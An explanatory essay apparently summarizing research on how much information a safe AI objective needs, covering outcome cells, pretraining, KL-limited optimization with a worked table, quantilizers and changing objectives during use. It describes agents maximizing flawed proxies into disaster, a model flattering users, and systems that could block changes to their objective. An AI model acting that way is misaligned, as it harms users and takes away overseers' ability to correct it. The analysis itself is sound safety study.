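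Even the larger figures in the table are not obviously prohibitive. A 290-kilobyte file can hold 2.3 million bits, and a 290-megabyte file can hold 2.3 billion. Collecting that much information through human comparisons would be very expensive, but there are other sources.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

The theorem assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. This was also true in Song and colleagues' first simulation, which used 500 randomly scored answers. In their second, the score was a weighted sum of 16 features. If people's true reward had that form and the designer knew the features, 16 weights of 32 bits each would specify it very precisely. Those 512 bits would be enough however rarely the agent could attain any particular outcome.

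The March paper considers one kind of resemblance by dividing outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells have independent rewards, so an agent can generalize perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The same bound holds, with the attainability of a cell replacing that of an outcome.

The paper argues that this would barely help. Suppose nothing in the environment depends on chance, and whenever the agent can attain one outcome in a cell, it can attain all the others. A cell is then exactly as attainable as each outcome in it, so the bound doesn't change.

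The bound depends mostly on this second assumption. A town that wants a bridge repaired usually doesn't care which of many schedules the builders follow, and if one is impossible, another may be fine. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63% chance of being able to attain at least one of them. If this holds for every cell, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. Real cases probably lie in between, because whatever makes one plan impossible often rules out similar plans.

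One very attainable cell is enough to make the bound small. Suppose people place about the same value on all outcomes in which the agent stops and leaves everything alone, so that these outcomes form one cell. Because an agent could stop in nearly any environment, the bound would fall to little more than two bits. The theorem concerns only safety, not how to make the agent useful.

### What a pretrained model may already know

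A common reply to such results is that human values have a structure that language models already learn from text. Ten trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can contain up to 150 trillion bits, about 64,000 times the largest requirement in the table's first column. Much of that text is repetitive, and only a small part is about what people value, but the margin is large.

Pretraining could supply most of the information a safe objective needs. If a model had already learned a million concepts, and one of them matched what people want, 20 more bits would be enough to select it. The theorem would still hold, because its bound applies to all the information in the objective, whatever its source.

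It is harder to ensure that the selected concept is the right one and that the agent's objective depends on it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's scores were not safe to maximize, even though the model had learned a lot about medicine from text. The stronger judge caught many of its errors, so better models may reduce the problem.

Training may also tend to produce harmless objectives. In one of their proofs, Cross and colleagues construct a catastrophic objective by adding a very thin spike to people's true value function, at the point they like least. They call this construction unnatural and cite evidence that machine learning tends to find simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, so they can't turn this tendency into a probability of catastrophe without knowing more about training.

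### Agents that optimize less

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its objective almost perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that no realistic system fully satisfies its specified objective, because of errors in approximation, estimation and optimization. This makes the theorem less applicable to real systems but doesn't necessarily make them safe, because a system that departs from its specified objective may competently pursue another. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization.

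The March paper proves that limited optimization can bring gains even when the objective contains very little information. The agent starts with a mixture of the best courses of action it could choose without any information. As in RLHF with a KL penalty, it then multiplies each probability by exp(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ is 1/β, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

By the theorem, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the starting mixture. The only condition is that some courses of action in the mixture may turn out better than others.

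The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. A slight increase in λ raises the probability of actions with above-average proxy reward. The noise is equally likely to raise the proxy reward of good and bad actions, so its effects cancel on average and leave a small gain from the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover proxies with systematic errors, and it gives no minimum size for the gain.

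The useful range can be narrow. Suppose an agent has two ordinary methods with true values of 1 and 0.8, and uses each about half the time. One time in a million, it uses a disastrous third method with a true value of 0. The proxy scores the three methods 1, 0 and 10.

| λ | Chance of the disastrous method | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
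| 1.5 | 54% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 |

Doubling λ from 1 to 2 turns a modest improvement into a disaster.

Cross and colleagues suggest using quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor, instead. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of possible actions, such as the top 1%. Picking from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as before. In the example, the quantilizer would use the disastrous method one time in 10,000 and the better ordinary method the rest of the time, for an average value of 0.9999. The protection depends on how rare disasters were before. If the agent had used the disastrous method one time in 100, the quantilizer would use it every time.

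Companies usually deploy a trained model with its parameters fixed, and the deployed model doesn't explicitly maximize anything. The March paper leaves open whether it could still behave as if it were maximizing a fixed objective.

### Changing the objective during use

The numbers in the theorem are large because the designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows what the agent can attain. If the designer in the million-group example could wait until chance had selected a group, identifying the first safe outcome in that group would take about eight bits on average, instead of millions.

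Finding that outcome could still take more than eight questions. A person who checked outcomes one at a time until they found a safe one would have to judge 100 on average. They would also have to recognize a safe outcome from its description, before the agent brought it about.

The March paper proposes that agents keep learning people's preferences while in use. People could give feedback on what they see the agent do, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could look for evidence of those preferences in its surroundings. The first two methods resemble the rounds of fresh comparisons that Kim and colleagues analysed, except that the agent is already in use. The paper offers no theorem about how well this would work.

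Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a guarantee for their model. People choose a new objective at regular intervals, and it includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which add the most utility per unit of the limited resource. In the recommendation example, revenue and quality have the highest sensitivity at the start, so the designers' original objective is right for a while. People should stop the system at the midpoint, when all four sensitivities are equal.

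If the system can also hold constant every attribute outside the current objective, people can do even better by repeatedly choosing an objective with only the most and least sensitive attributes. The system then trades one for the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, which in the example is the midpoint, with a utility of 20.

The first guarantee requires a system that reduces an omitted attribute only as much as needed to improve the included ones. A system that might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue could do harm immediately, and only switching it off at once would rule out a loss. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond and must not prevent them from changing its objective.

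People must also know which attributes matter most at each step. Fresh feedback doesn't guarantee that they do, since the users who tested GPT-4o's April update approved of its flattery.
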